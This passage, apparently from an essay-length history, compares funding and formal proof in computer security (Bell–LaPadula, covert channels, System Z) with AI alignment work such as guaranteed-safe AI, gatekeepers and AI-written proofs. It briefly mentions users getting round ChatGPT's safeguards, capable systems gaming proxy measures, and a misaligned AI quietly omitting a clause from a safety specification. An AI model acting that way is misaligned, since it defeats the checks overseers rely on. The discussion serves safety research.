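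Alignment laboratories, however, can spend money on computing power, which was of little use to Wulf's colleagues. If AI systems can do part of the research, buying more computing power lets a laboratory do more of it. Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its first budget if this works. But its founders warn that AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch in work that relies on judgement, and that automation may not succeed in time. If it fails, the shortage of people will limit what the money can do, as it did in security.

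### Federal money in the United States

American public funding has been small. In February 2023 the NSF invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme with $20 million to spend over two years. The NSF ran it with two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave the programme $5 million.

In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF asked for systems whose developers could explain, with rigorous evidence, why they were safe in unpredictable surroundings. The failures it wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", as the robot vacuum cleaner did. It excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers and research that made systems safer only by making them more accurate.

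The first awards, worth $10.9 million, went to eleven projects. Most of them concerned robots, vehicles, power grids and similar machinery, according to the NSF. A Harvard project on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, was one of the few to address the systems that most worry alignment researchers. The NSF has since archived the call. For comparison, the NSF put $25.4 million into a single set of awards from its standing programme for computer security, which it described as one of its largest.

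In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model and why it acts as it does), control, and robustness against attack. DARPA set up the programme, AI Forge, with the NSF and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) defines control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is very close to what this history calls alignment.

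AI Forge has a customer in the military, with sponsors that include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command. In January 2026, officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met eight AI companies to agree on the problems it would work on. DARPA argues that industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. One is how to let an AI agent work with data at several levels of classification without leaking any of it to the wrong level, much as the Military Airlift Command wanted its mainframes to do in 1970.

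Universities responded quickly. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page reports nearly 130 replies to its first request for information. In August 2026 the AI Forge research forum listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. By November its organisers had set out challenges for a second cycle and added a fourth subject, how to justify continued trust in a system (AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*). It is unclear how much research the federal government had paid for by then.

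AI Forge's terms are better than those of the old military programmes on openness but worse on duration. PITAC complained in 2005 that classified research shut out most university scientists. AI Forge pays for unclassified work and asks researchers to release the results under permissive open-source licences, although only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Each award lasts only twelve months. In a letter in Marge (2026), *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the programme manager described projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, and the first cycle had a limit of $1.5 million. These are good sums for a year's work, but Wulf complained about money that came in short bursts. A professor can't offer a doctoral student four years of support on a twelve-month award. DARPA plans new calls about every six months, so a team that wins several awards in a row might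 be able to.

The U.S. federal government spends much more on using AI than on making it reliable. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science, while the White House's science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

### Sponsors who don't need the answer

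The state was the first to fund computer security, and manufacturers preferred not to raise the subject. Charities and AI companies supported alignment research before governments did much, and the companies advertise their interest in it. This looks like an easier start, since nobody had to force the industry to admit there was a problem.

The Air Force, however, needed the answer for its own computers. Neither AISI nor Coefficient Giving needs aligned AI for its daily work. British ministers have argued on economic grounds that distrust holds back the use of AI and that alignment research would remove this obstacle. Their argument resembles the Anderson panel's case for security research, but the panel also estimated yearly losses, and the ministers have no equivalent figure.

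This gives a charity or a research ministry more freedom. It can pay for theory that may be useless for ten years, and it has no reason to narrow the subject to one user's needs, as the military did. It can also stop funding the work at any time without harming its own operations. A customer has more reason to continue, though the collapse of Project Guardian shows that this may not be enough.

The AI companies are the sponsors most like customers, because they have to sell and use the systems. They probably do a large share of all alignment research, but there is no reliable total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company as investing heavily in alignment and safety, but this spending is hard to separate because the same engineers and computers often serve both safety and the product. Resolution's founders treat the gap between themselves and the companies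 as very large, and hoped $160 million would bring them closer to an even footing.

Companies give much less to outsiders, and the amounts are easier to count. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total and nearly half of the £12 million added in February 2026. Other gifts come in kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service. Such credits are useful to a university group and cost the company less than the same amount in cash.

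### Independence and access

Irving and the other founders of Resolution considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they might find only obstacles to alignment. In that case they want to announce it loudly, which they think is easier from outside ("We might need to yell"). They also believe that safety research inside the companies has settled on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that people who join with a different plan tend to get drawn into urgent work on the next model.

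*The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities, and neglect alignment theory and the close study of small models. An industry fund for outside researchers has also concentrated on such testing.

Both sources have something to gain from the argument, since Resolution was recruiting staff and the other piece was asking for donations. But OpenAI concedes part of it. Mia Glaese, one of its vice-presidents for research, said when the company joined the Alignment Project that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Companies could narrow alignment without suppressing any results, by paying for the questions they care about, as military sponsors did in computer security.

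The Alignment Project offers some protection against this. OpenAI's contribution goes into a common fund, and AISI runs the selection. A company that disliked the choices could leave, but it would withdraw only its own share.

The counterargument is that only the companies have the most capable models and enough computing power to study them properly. Resolution accepts much of this. By staying outside the companies, its founders gave up easy access to models and the chance to watch training as it happens. They expect that some of the best models will be unavailable to the public for long periods, and that companies may refuse to share them with groups that can't protect them from theft. In some cases a company may not be free to share a model, because others have a say in who gets access. The need for security is one of Resolution's arguments for being large, because good security is expensive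 and a big organisation can spread the cost over many projects.

Computer security researchers depended less on the companies whose systems they studied. The Pentagon could buy Multics from Honeywell, and MITRE built its kernel for an ordinary minicomputer, so researchers could own the systems they studied, whatever the manufacturer thought of the results. An alignment researcher with a charitable grant may still need a company's permission to run the crucial experiment, and the company can withdraw that permission.

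The reply therefore supports giving outsiders access to models, but is a poor argument for having companies pay their salaries. Governments can help to separate access from company funding. AI Forge promises universities access to frontier models and computing power, and AISI has priority access to leading models for its own staff. Until such arrangements are dependable, independent money will probably be most useful in theory and in work on small models. This research needs the least help from the companies and, if the critics are right, is what they are least likely to fund.

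## The Bell–LaPadula model and the attempt to prove systems secure

Some of the military funding of the 1970s paid for mathematics. Roger Schell had little faith in tiger teams and wanted the evaluation of a system to be more than "a mere game of wits with an attacker" (quoted in MacKenzie and Pottinger). Given a mathematical definition of security, an evaluator could check that the kernel satisfied it instead of having to imagine every possible attack.

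The field adopted the definition that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at MITRE between 1972 and 1976 with Air Force money. In their first report, *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), they insisted on absolute rather than approximate answers. Their aim was more ambitious than that of the NSA's code-makers, who typically settled for a very low probability that an enemy would break a code.

### Subjects, objects and labels

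In the model, a subject is a running program that acts for a user, and an object is anything that holds information, such as a file. Every subject and object has a label with a classification (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and a set of need-to-know categories, such as nuclear weapons. One label dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A Top Secret label without the nuclear weapons category doesn't dominate a Secret label that has it.

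The mature version of the model dates from 1976. John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory, its sharpest critic, restated it in a short note of 1985 (McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*). At any moment the system is in a state (b, M, f):

- b is the set of accesses that are open now. Each is a triple (s, o, x), which means that subject s has object o open in mode x. The mode can be read, append (adding to a file without seeing it), write (both seeing and changing it) or execute.
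- M is a table of permissions, showing what each subject may do to each object.
- f gives the labels: label(o) for an object, clearance(s) for the highest level a subject may use, and level(s) for the level at which it is working now. A subject's clearance always dominates its current level.

A state is secure if every open access meets three conditions:

1. No reading up: if x is read or write, clearance(s) dominates label(o).
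2. No writing down: level(s) dominates label(o) if x is read, equals it if x is write, and is dominated by it if x is append.
3. Permission: M lists x among the things that s may do to o.

The first condition copies the ordinary rule for classified documents. The second, which Bell and LaPadula called the star property, had no counterpart in the rules for paper documents, because the armed services trusted a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified file. They could not trust every program the officer might run. Daniel Edwards, an NSA representative on the Anderson panel, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for a program that does its advertised job but also secretly breaks security.

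### A Trojan horse at work

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance keeps a war plan in a Top Secret file. A spy with no clearance offers the analyst a program for sorting files, then creates an unclassified file called "notes" and gives everyone permission to add to it. When the analyst runs the program, it becomes a subject with the analyst's clearance and a current level of Top Secret. Three requests then follow.

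| Request | Rule against reading up | Rule against writing down |
|---|---|---|
| The program reads the war plan (Top Secret) | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The program appends the plan to "notes" (Unclassified) | Satisfied | Broken, because Top Secret is above Unclassified |
| The spy reads "notes" (Unclassified) | Satisfied | Satisfied |

If the kernel enforces only the first rule, it grants all three requests, and the spy gets the plan although nobody has read anything above their own clearance. If it also enforces the second rule, it blocks the program from copying the plan. This works even when nobody has identified the program as malicious, so nobody has to search every program on the machine for malicious code. An analyst who wants to write an unclassified notice can log in at the Unclassified level, but then no program running for the analyst can open the plan.

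### The basic security theorem

A running system changes state with every request it grants. Bell and LaPadula wrote a system as Σ(R, D, W, z₀), where R is the set of requests, D the set of decisions, W the set of changes of state that the system can make, and z₀ its initial state. The system is secure if every state it can reach is secure. In slightly simplified notation, the basic security theorem is:

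Σ(R, D, W, z₀) is secure if and only if z₀ is secure and, for every change in W from (b, M, f) to (b′, M′, f′),

1. every access that is in b′ but not in b meets the three conditions under M′ and f′, and
2. no access in b that fails one of the conditions under M′ and f′ remains in b′.

A system stays secure if it starts secure, never grants forbidden access, and revokes any access that a change of labels or permissions has made forbidden. The proof is by induction. If one state is secure, the last two conditions ensure that the next one is too, and so on for as long as the machine runs. A designer can therefore check each kind of request once instead of checking every possible sequence of requests. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel built to such a model could not be penetrated, even by clever attacks "that the kernel designers never contemplated".

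### From the model to the machine

The theorem is about a mathematical model, so someone still had to show that a real kernel matched it. Millen (1978), in *Causal System Security*, describes the two-stage plan that MITRE and the Air Force followed. Designers first wrote a formal specification of what each kernel function changes and proved that the specified functions kept the rules. They were then to prove that the code did what the specification said. For the function that opens a file, the first proof would show that the design never grants a forbidden access, and the second would show that the programmer hadn't, for instance, reversed the comparison of labels.

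Neither proof would reveal an error introduced by the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, or by the chips that carry out those instructions. Millen found the state of the art in both areas disappointing.

The star property could also reject secure programs when applied to detailed code. Suppose a program has two instructions, one that copies an unclassified variable U1 into another, U2, and one that copies a secret variable S1 into S2. The program has to read S1 and write to U2, so it breaks the rule against writing down, even though nothing secret reaches U2. The rule is sufficient for secrecy but not necessary. Millen and his colleague Frederick Furtek tried to replace it for detailed code with a definition based on what an observer of the unclassified outputs could deduce about the secret inputs.

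### What the provers and projects achieved

By 1972 many academic computer scientists were studying how to prove programs correct, partly because people generally felt that the usual ways of writing software weren't working. People who worried about military secrets had a special reason to pay for this research, because proof seemed to offer certainty. A series of government grants supported the work at SRI, a research institute in California. SRI's early proofs relied on a theorem prover (a program that helps people find and check proofs) by Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore.

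SRI's main project was the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), begun in 1973. Its designers specified a complete operating system in 400 pages and did much of the work of proving that the specification satisfied the model, but they did far less to verify the code. Their 1980 report suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". The design relied on capabilities, unforgeable tokens that give a program particular rights over a particular object. In his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, credits PSOS with a good deal of new research. But he adds that it left open how the system should create the first token, and that there was no efficient way to find out which users held tokens for which objects.

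Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, concentrated on the code. They verified 35 to 40 percent of their kernel and said they could do the rest with enough resources, but they never finished.

KSOS, Ford Aerospace's version of Unix with a kernel, and SCOMP, Honeywell's secure communications computer, aimed to prove only the design. In May 1982 the officials drafting the government's criteria listed both as examples of what was only just possible. They also described a higher class, with proved code, but could give no example of it. SCOMP became the first product to earn A1, the top grade in the Orange Book. The proof tools were slow and couldn't process a complex specification completely, so the team did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never broke even on them.

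The most ambitious practical project was Autodin II, a Defense Department network meant to carry data of several classifications. The department awarded the contract in 1976 without properly defining its requirements, and a court case followed over the meaning of "formal specification". The programmers at the System Development Corporation, one of the contractors, couldn't understand the specifications, so the company gave them to a separate team of mathematicians. The programmers finished first, and the mathematicians ended up writing the specification from the code. A specification written this way is likely to repeat the code's mistakes, which defeats much of its purpose. The network was two and a half years late when it obtained its security approval, and the department cancelled it in 1982 in favour of a more conventional design that relied on encryption. On a later project, the same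 company taught its programmers the notation and had its mathematicians read the code, which worked much better.

Developers did prove the code of one early program, the Encrypted Packet Interface. They verified its more than 4,000 lines with Gypsy, a system from the University of Texas. There were probably fewer than 200 specialists trained to do this work, and each could verify perhaps two to six lines a day. At that rate, proving the code of SCOMP's kernel, which had about 10,000 lines, would have taken roughly 8 to 23 person-years.

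The government therefore asked only for proof of the design, even for its top grade. Boyer and Moore, who had left SRI by then, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because proving a design doesn't show that the program that runs is correct. Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS, thought the policy was sensible. He argued that proving the code is pointless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone has proved a whole product, the manufacturer is selling a version three or four releases newer. Neumann had the better argument about where to put limited effort, since trying to prove a design can expose its flaws early. But Boyer and Moore were right that customers told that a system was "proved secure" would believe more than anyone had shown.

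### Programs that had to break the rules

A program that manages a shared printer has to read both Top Secret and unclassified documents and put each in the right queue. If it runs at Top Secret, the star property prevents it from writing to the unclassified queue. If it runs at a lower level, it can't read the Top Secret documents. The program therefore needs an exemption from the star property, unless the owner buys a separate printing system for each classification.

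The MITRE team ran into this difficulty when it built its prototype kernel, and the model came to include "trusted subjects", programs that the star property doesn't bind. Programs that made backup copies or handled network connections needed the same exemption. Somebody then had to prove that each exempt program would never mix information of different levels, even under attack. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of trusted software outside its kernel, as much as in the kernel. The exemptions therefore removed much of the advantage of a small kernel.

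Schaefer recalls that in KSOS, SCOMP and a similar project for IBM mainframes, nobody could verify some of these programs directly against the rules on the flow of information. A scheduler, for example, which decides whose program runs next, needs information about activity at every security level to work efficiently, and a malicious program can exploit its decisions to send signals. This difficulty was one reason why specialists began to call their systems "trusted" instead of "secure".

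### Covert channels

A covert channel is a way to pass information that the security model doesn't cover. Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the term into the open literature in 1973. Suppose the Trojan horse in the earlier example can no longer write to "notes" but can still open it for reading, since the rules allow a Top Secret program to read an unclassified file. Most systems prevent one program from changing a file while another is reading it. The spy's program repeatedly tries to write to the file. If the system refuses, the Trojan horse must be reading it, and the spy records a 1. If the system accepts, the spy records a 0. At ten digits a second, a message of 1,000 characters would take less than a quarter of an hour, and no access would break any of the three conditions.

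A program can also send signals through the timing of its actions, for example by keeping the processor busy until an agreed moment. Having many users on the machine makes such a signal noisy and slow, but a patient spy can still recover it. Designers could close some channels by giving each user what looks like a private copy of a shared resource, but this often slowed the machine badly for everyone else.

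A mathematical result of 1976 showed that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary configuration of an arbitrary protection system is safe. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The safety question might still be answerable for particular systems. Bell and LaPadula had begun by demanding absolute answers, but the team that built a kernel for IBM's mainframes concluded that in practice it could only reduce covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths", which meant deciding how fast the system could leak information.

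### System Z

Trusted subjects and covert channels made the model hard to apply, but McLean objected to the model itself. In his 1985 note, he reversed the rule against writing down, so that a program could copy secrets into unclassified files (his example was the *Washington Post*). He then proved the basic security theorem for the reversed model. The same proof works for almost any conditions one calls "secure", so the theorem gives no reason to think that Bell and LaPadula chose the right ones.

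In June 1986 McLean posted a more striking example, called System Z, to an online forum, and he published it the next year (McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*). System Z starts in a secure state, and its only operation is responding to access requests. Whenever a subject requests any kind of access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in M and grants the request.

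If the spy asks System Z for the war plan, the plan becomes unclassified and the spy reads it. Nobody has read up or written down, because there is now only one level, and M lists the permission. Every state System Z reaches is therefore secure by the definition, and the system satisfies the theorem, even though it gives anyone access to anything. The three conditions apply to each state separately and don't limit how labels may change from one state to the next.

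Some defenders replied that the model had always implicitly forbidden such label changes, under what they called the tranquillity principle. McLean answered that the 1976 text doesn't contain the principle and that one of the text's sample rules violates it. In any case, a total ban on changing labels would make a system too rigid to use.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, instead compared the model to Newton's theory of gravitation, which describes some things very well and leaves others out. He argued that the model covered three aspects of security and was never presented as covering them all, and that anyone who disliked System Z could add a rule against it. He also thought some users would want something like System Z. For example, forward observers who carry a computer into battle may need to erase every file and mark the whole machine unclassified when the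 enemy is about to overrun them.

Bell and McLean agreed that System Z satisfies the definition. Bell was right that he and LaPadula had claimed less than their critics supposed, but his example tends to support McLean's argument. The observers' machine is safe because it erases the files first, and Bell himself says that the model doesn't show the erasing. In the model, the observers' machine and one that leaks its secrets make the same change of state. Other people had also claimed far more than Bell did. McLean quotes the government's criteria of 1983, which called the star property "sufficient" to prevent Trojan horses from compromising information. System Z illustrates a problem that Russell and his co-authors later warned of in AI, that a system can be correctly proved to meet the wrong requirements.

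Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI offered a more general definition in the 1980s. Under their principle of noninterference, nothing one group of users does may affect what another group can see. This covers covert channels as well as files, but critics found it even more restrictive in practice. McLean suspected no single definition would work and each application needed its own. The Naval Research Laboratory had already moved in that direction in 1984, when Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and McLean published a security model for military message systems. It included a security officer and special roles for tasks such as lowering a classification.

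### Correct but hard to use

People who had to work under such rules often disliked them. Schaefer saw this in the late 1960s with ADEPT-50, an earlier time-sharing system that gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in the session. Users in the Pentagon would save a file and find that no one else could open it. Twenty years later, new users still found the two rules confusing and frustrating. Most senior managers at the government's computer security centre refused to use any of the commercial systems it had approved.

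Bell and LaPadula noticed in 1973 that a machine can be correct and still be of little use. To explain their method, they described a coffee machine that charges ten cents. A customer who puts in a nickel and then a quarter gets the quarter back and no coffee, however many times they try. The machine does what its designers specified, but it might not make its owner much money.

### What proof did for the field's standing

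Most of these projects ended without a usable product, and SCOMP, which did reach the market, lost money. The work on proof was still one of the better things that happened to computer security as a discipline. MacKenzie and Pottinger connect it with a central question of computer science, how to know what a program will do when it is too complicated to test completely. That question interested many people who were not concerned with military secrets. A researcher who might have thought passwords and locked rooms were not worth studying could work on proof and publish the results.

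In 1980 Steve Walker, who then ran the Defense Department's computer security programme, said he had made formal verification the main technology it supported. Security became the leading early application of formal verification in the United States, and security funders paid for much of the development of the country's theorem provers. By about 1987 the Oxford computer scientist Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, was lecturing at the NSA.

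The funding also caused problems for the provers. The government endorsed three sets of tools for use in its top grade, and the developers had to convert them to run on Multics just when other people were moving to their own computers. Export controls then limited who could use the tools. Walker complained that officials were killing the technologies they were supposed to promote, like vines growing over oak trees.

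Proof had won security the attention of some very able computer scientists, but Wulf's count of researchers in 2001 showed that it hadn't brought large numbers of people into the subject. Theorem proving may have gained more from the connection than security did, since its tools were also useful for aircraft and other systems whose failure could kill people. If alignment researchers try to gain standing through mathematics, some of the benefit will probably go to the mathematics they use.

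Researchers in the 1970s had hoped to prove a kernel's code correct, and this was eventually done for seL4, a small operating system kernel of somewhat under 10,000 lines. Its developers proved, with a computer checking the steps, that the code does what its specification says. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the verification took 20 person-years, and gives the figure to show how much labour AI-written proofs might save. Twenty person-years is within the range that Gypsy's rate implies for SCOMP's kernel, so by this rough measure proof did not take much less labour per line than before. The seL4 team had enough time and money to finish, but few others would have, since the kernels of ordinary commercial systems run to millions of lines.

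## Mathematical guarantees for AI systems

A proof about a security kernel covers only what happens inside a computer. An AI system that drives a car or gives medical advice affects people outside it, so a proof that it is safe also needs a mathematical description of the world those people live in. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods that rely on such descriptions. The methods have three parts:

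- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, using the world model to work out what its actions would do, and produces evidence that other people can audit.

The evidence may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. Among verifiers, improvised tests rank lowest and a proof short enough for a person to read ranks highest. The highest-ranked specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts", and nobody expects to see one soon.

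Like the Anderson panel in 1972, Dalrymple and his co-authors began with the weakness of testing. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent a decade. The comparison is encouraging, but it is harder to specify what an AI system should do than what a bridge should do.

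This approach can work without anyone understanding the AI system itself, as long as a verifier approves each action before the system carries it out. The arrangement, often called a gatekeeper, resembles the reference monitor. But a gatekeeper has to predict how an action will affect the world, whereas a security kernel only has to compare labels and permissions.

### A controller for a power grid

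*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme on such guarantees, gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid and must keep it stable. A much simplified version of this example shows how a proof would work.

Britain's grid runs at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose the specification says that it must stay within 0.5 Hz of the target. Let x be the present deviation in Hz, u the controller's correction, and w the disturbance from breakdowns and changes in demand. The world model says that the next deviation will be

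x′ = x + u + w, where w is always between −0.1 and 0.1.

Suppose the verifier has also established that the controller always cancels half the deviation, so that u = −x/2. If x is no more than 0.2 in either direction, then

|x′| ≤ |x|/2 + |w| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

A grid within 0.2 Hz of the target will therefore still be within 0.2 Hz after the next step, and so after every later one. The proof of Bell and LaPadula's theorem uses the same kind of induction.

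A real grid has far too many variables for this, and no simple formula describes what a neural network will do. Ammann proposes using a neural certificate instead. One AI system searches for a mathematical function that marks out a safe region like the 0.2 Hz band, and a small, trusted program checks that no step leads out of it. Finding the function may be very hard, but checking it is much easier.

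Even a perfect proof would leave a good deal to assumption.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A deviation within 0.2 Hz now will be within 0.2 Hz at the next step | Proved, given the model |
| No disturbance is larger than 0.1 Hz | Assumed |
| The real grid follows the equation | Assumed |
| The sensors report the true frequency | Assumed |
| The computer runs the controller that the verifier checked | Assumed, unless someone proves it separately |
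| A steady frequency is all that people want from the controller | Assumed |

If two power stations fail together and cause a disturbance of 0.6 Hz, the frequency can leave the permitted range even though the proof is correct. The last assumption can fail even when all the equipment works. A controller might keep the frequency steady by cutting power to a hospital, which the specification does not forbid. Engineers can add a clause about hospitals, but only if they think of it.

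ARIA, the agency that runs the programme, also wants monitors that compare what is happening with what the model predicts, and backup controllers that take over when the two differ. These would help with the failed power stations but not with the hospital, because a grid that has disconnected the hospital may still behave as the model predicts.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Harm to people is much harder to define than frequency, which instruments can measure. Dalrymple and his co-authors discuss this objection themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The designers could measure a proxy instead, such as the number of complaints, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system tries to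 minimize it. They could also forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

One reply is to choose a cautious specification that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The star property was one such specification, and it needed exemptions. Another reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. The designers of a self-driving car can't mathematically define what makes an image show a pedestrian, but they can require the car not to hit anyone. This works well for cars but is of little use for a chatbot, whose effects all come through what people do with its answers.

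Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim at, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is true, but a flawed specification may do more damage when the system is proven to meet it. People may monitor a system they know is imperfect, and a certificate gives them a reason to stop. Even McLean's System Z, which leaks information, would have qualified for such a certificate.

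A separate objection to the world model is that the world may be too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. The paper's first answer is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid controller that acts once a minute, with ε at one in a million, the bound is 99.86 percent for a day but only about 59 percent for a year. It is also unclear how anyone would establish that ε is one in a million.

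The second answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the system may only need to know enough to cause harm in one way, while a verifier has to rule out every way it could. The system's knowledge might also be buried in a network that nobody can read, so a verifier couldn't use it.

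"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that its method at least requires people to write them down in a world model. If the model assumes that disturbances stay below 0.1 Hz, an engineer who thinks that limit is too low can see it and dispute it. This is a good argument for the method, but it supports a weaker claim than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

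### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the backers of the Alignment Project, published its plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024 and started work in mid-2024. David Dalrymple, who led the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would help persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

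According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. The award would have been two-thirds the size of the whole Alignment Project, but ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple, says the plan changed because general AI models had improved faster than the agency expected and an international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build software and infrastructure with proven properties.

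ARIA has also redirected most of its work on applications towards cybersecurity. Its call for proposals (ARIA, 2026) cites DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that formal methods work outside the laboratory. In HACMS, formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, co-wrote a history of the programme.

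By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its money for tools but still had some to award for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The change of focus was probably a good use of public money, since software has many faults and attackers can now use AI to find them. It also moved the programme away from working out how to guarantee the behaviour of powerful AI systems and towards using them to prove things about ordinary programs.

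### The proofs of October 2026

The largest result of that kind came from a company, Anthropic. Its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods firm. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used free software.

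OSS-Fuzz works by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Each library has one or more small test programs that pass the input to it. A fuzzer can try only some of the possible inputs, and Claude's proofs cover all of them up to a fixed size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits. For each of 239 test programs, Claude proved a statement of this form:

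When the compiled program runs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, it exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory a program is allowed to use, and attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a machine. An assertion is a check that programmers put in their own code. Some of the statements to be proved were false at first because the libraries contained bugs that had gone undetected for years, so Claude had to fix the code before it could finish the proof.

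The proofs apply to the compiled code, so an error in the compiler can't undermine them. RISC-V is a fairly simple processor design, but a week later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, which is more complicated and much more common.

Claude's proofs don't cover code that the test programs never reach, and a real chip may differ from the model of it used in the proofs. The proofs also don't show that a library produces correct output. For example, an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy the statement Claude proved.

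The software beneath a verified program can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a common data compression library, that had been verified in the language Lean. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, a classic memory error, in Lean's supporting software, which nobody had proved correct.

### The cost of proof and the choice of what to prove

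Proof was difficult in computer security because it took a lot of labour and because it was hard to choose what to prove. AI is quickly removing the first difficulty. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, mostly without help. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had begun a collaborative project to produce such a proof, which he expected to take years.

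*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why AI is unusually well suited to writing proofs. Language models sometimes produce nonsense, but this does no harm in a proof, because a small checking program rejects every invalid step and the model has to try again. People can therefore use proofs from an AI system they don't trust at all.

A checking program can't reject a bad specification in the same way. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool. Cherny asked a Claude model to describe a piece of the company's software formally and look for errors, and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the corrections but say the exercise can't yet show that the software is correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and the properties someone chose.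 They think choosing these well is now the main constraint. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but ARIA has reached much the same view. Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions as proof becomes automatic.

Claude's work on the 123 libraries avoided this difficulty by using a property that hardly anyone would dispute, since nobody wants an image decoder to crash. There is no equally obvious property for an AI system that advises patients or negotiates contracts.

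Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest that AI could also help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and looking for situations in which two candidates give different results. A good AI system might well have asked the grid's engineers about hospitals. People would still have to choose between the candidates, and they would need some confidence in the AI. If a misaligned system drafted the specification and left out an important clause, the proof checker would accept the result. Ammann concedes that the benefit of using AI here depends partly on how aligned and reliable the models are, so the programme can't replace research on alignment.

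### Looking inside the network

A complete explanation of how a neural network produces its behaviour would make some of this easier. Researchers could find out whether a chatbot believed its advice was harmful, or translate what the network had learned into ordinary code that proof tools can handle. Finding such an explanation was the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team for a long time.

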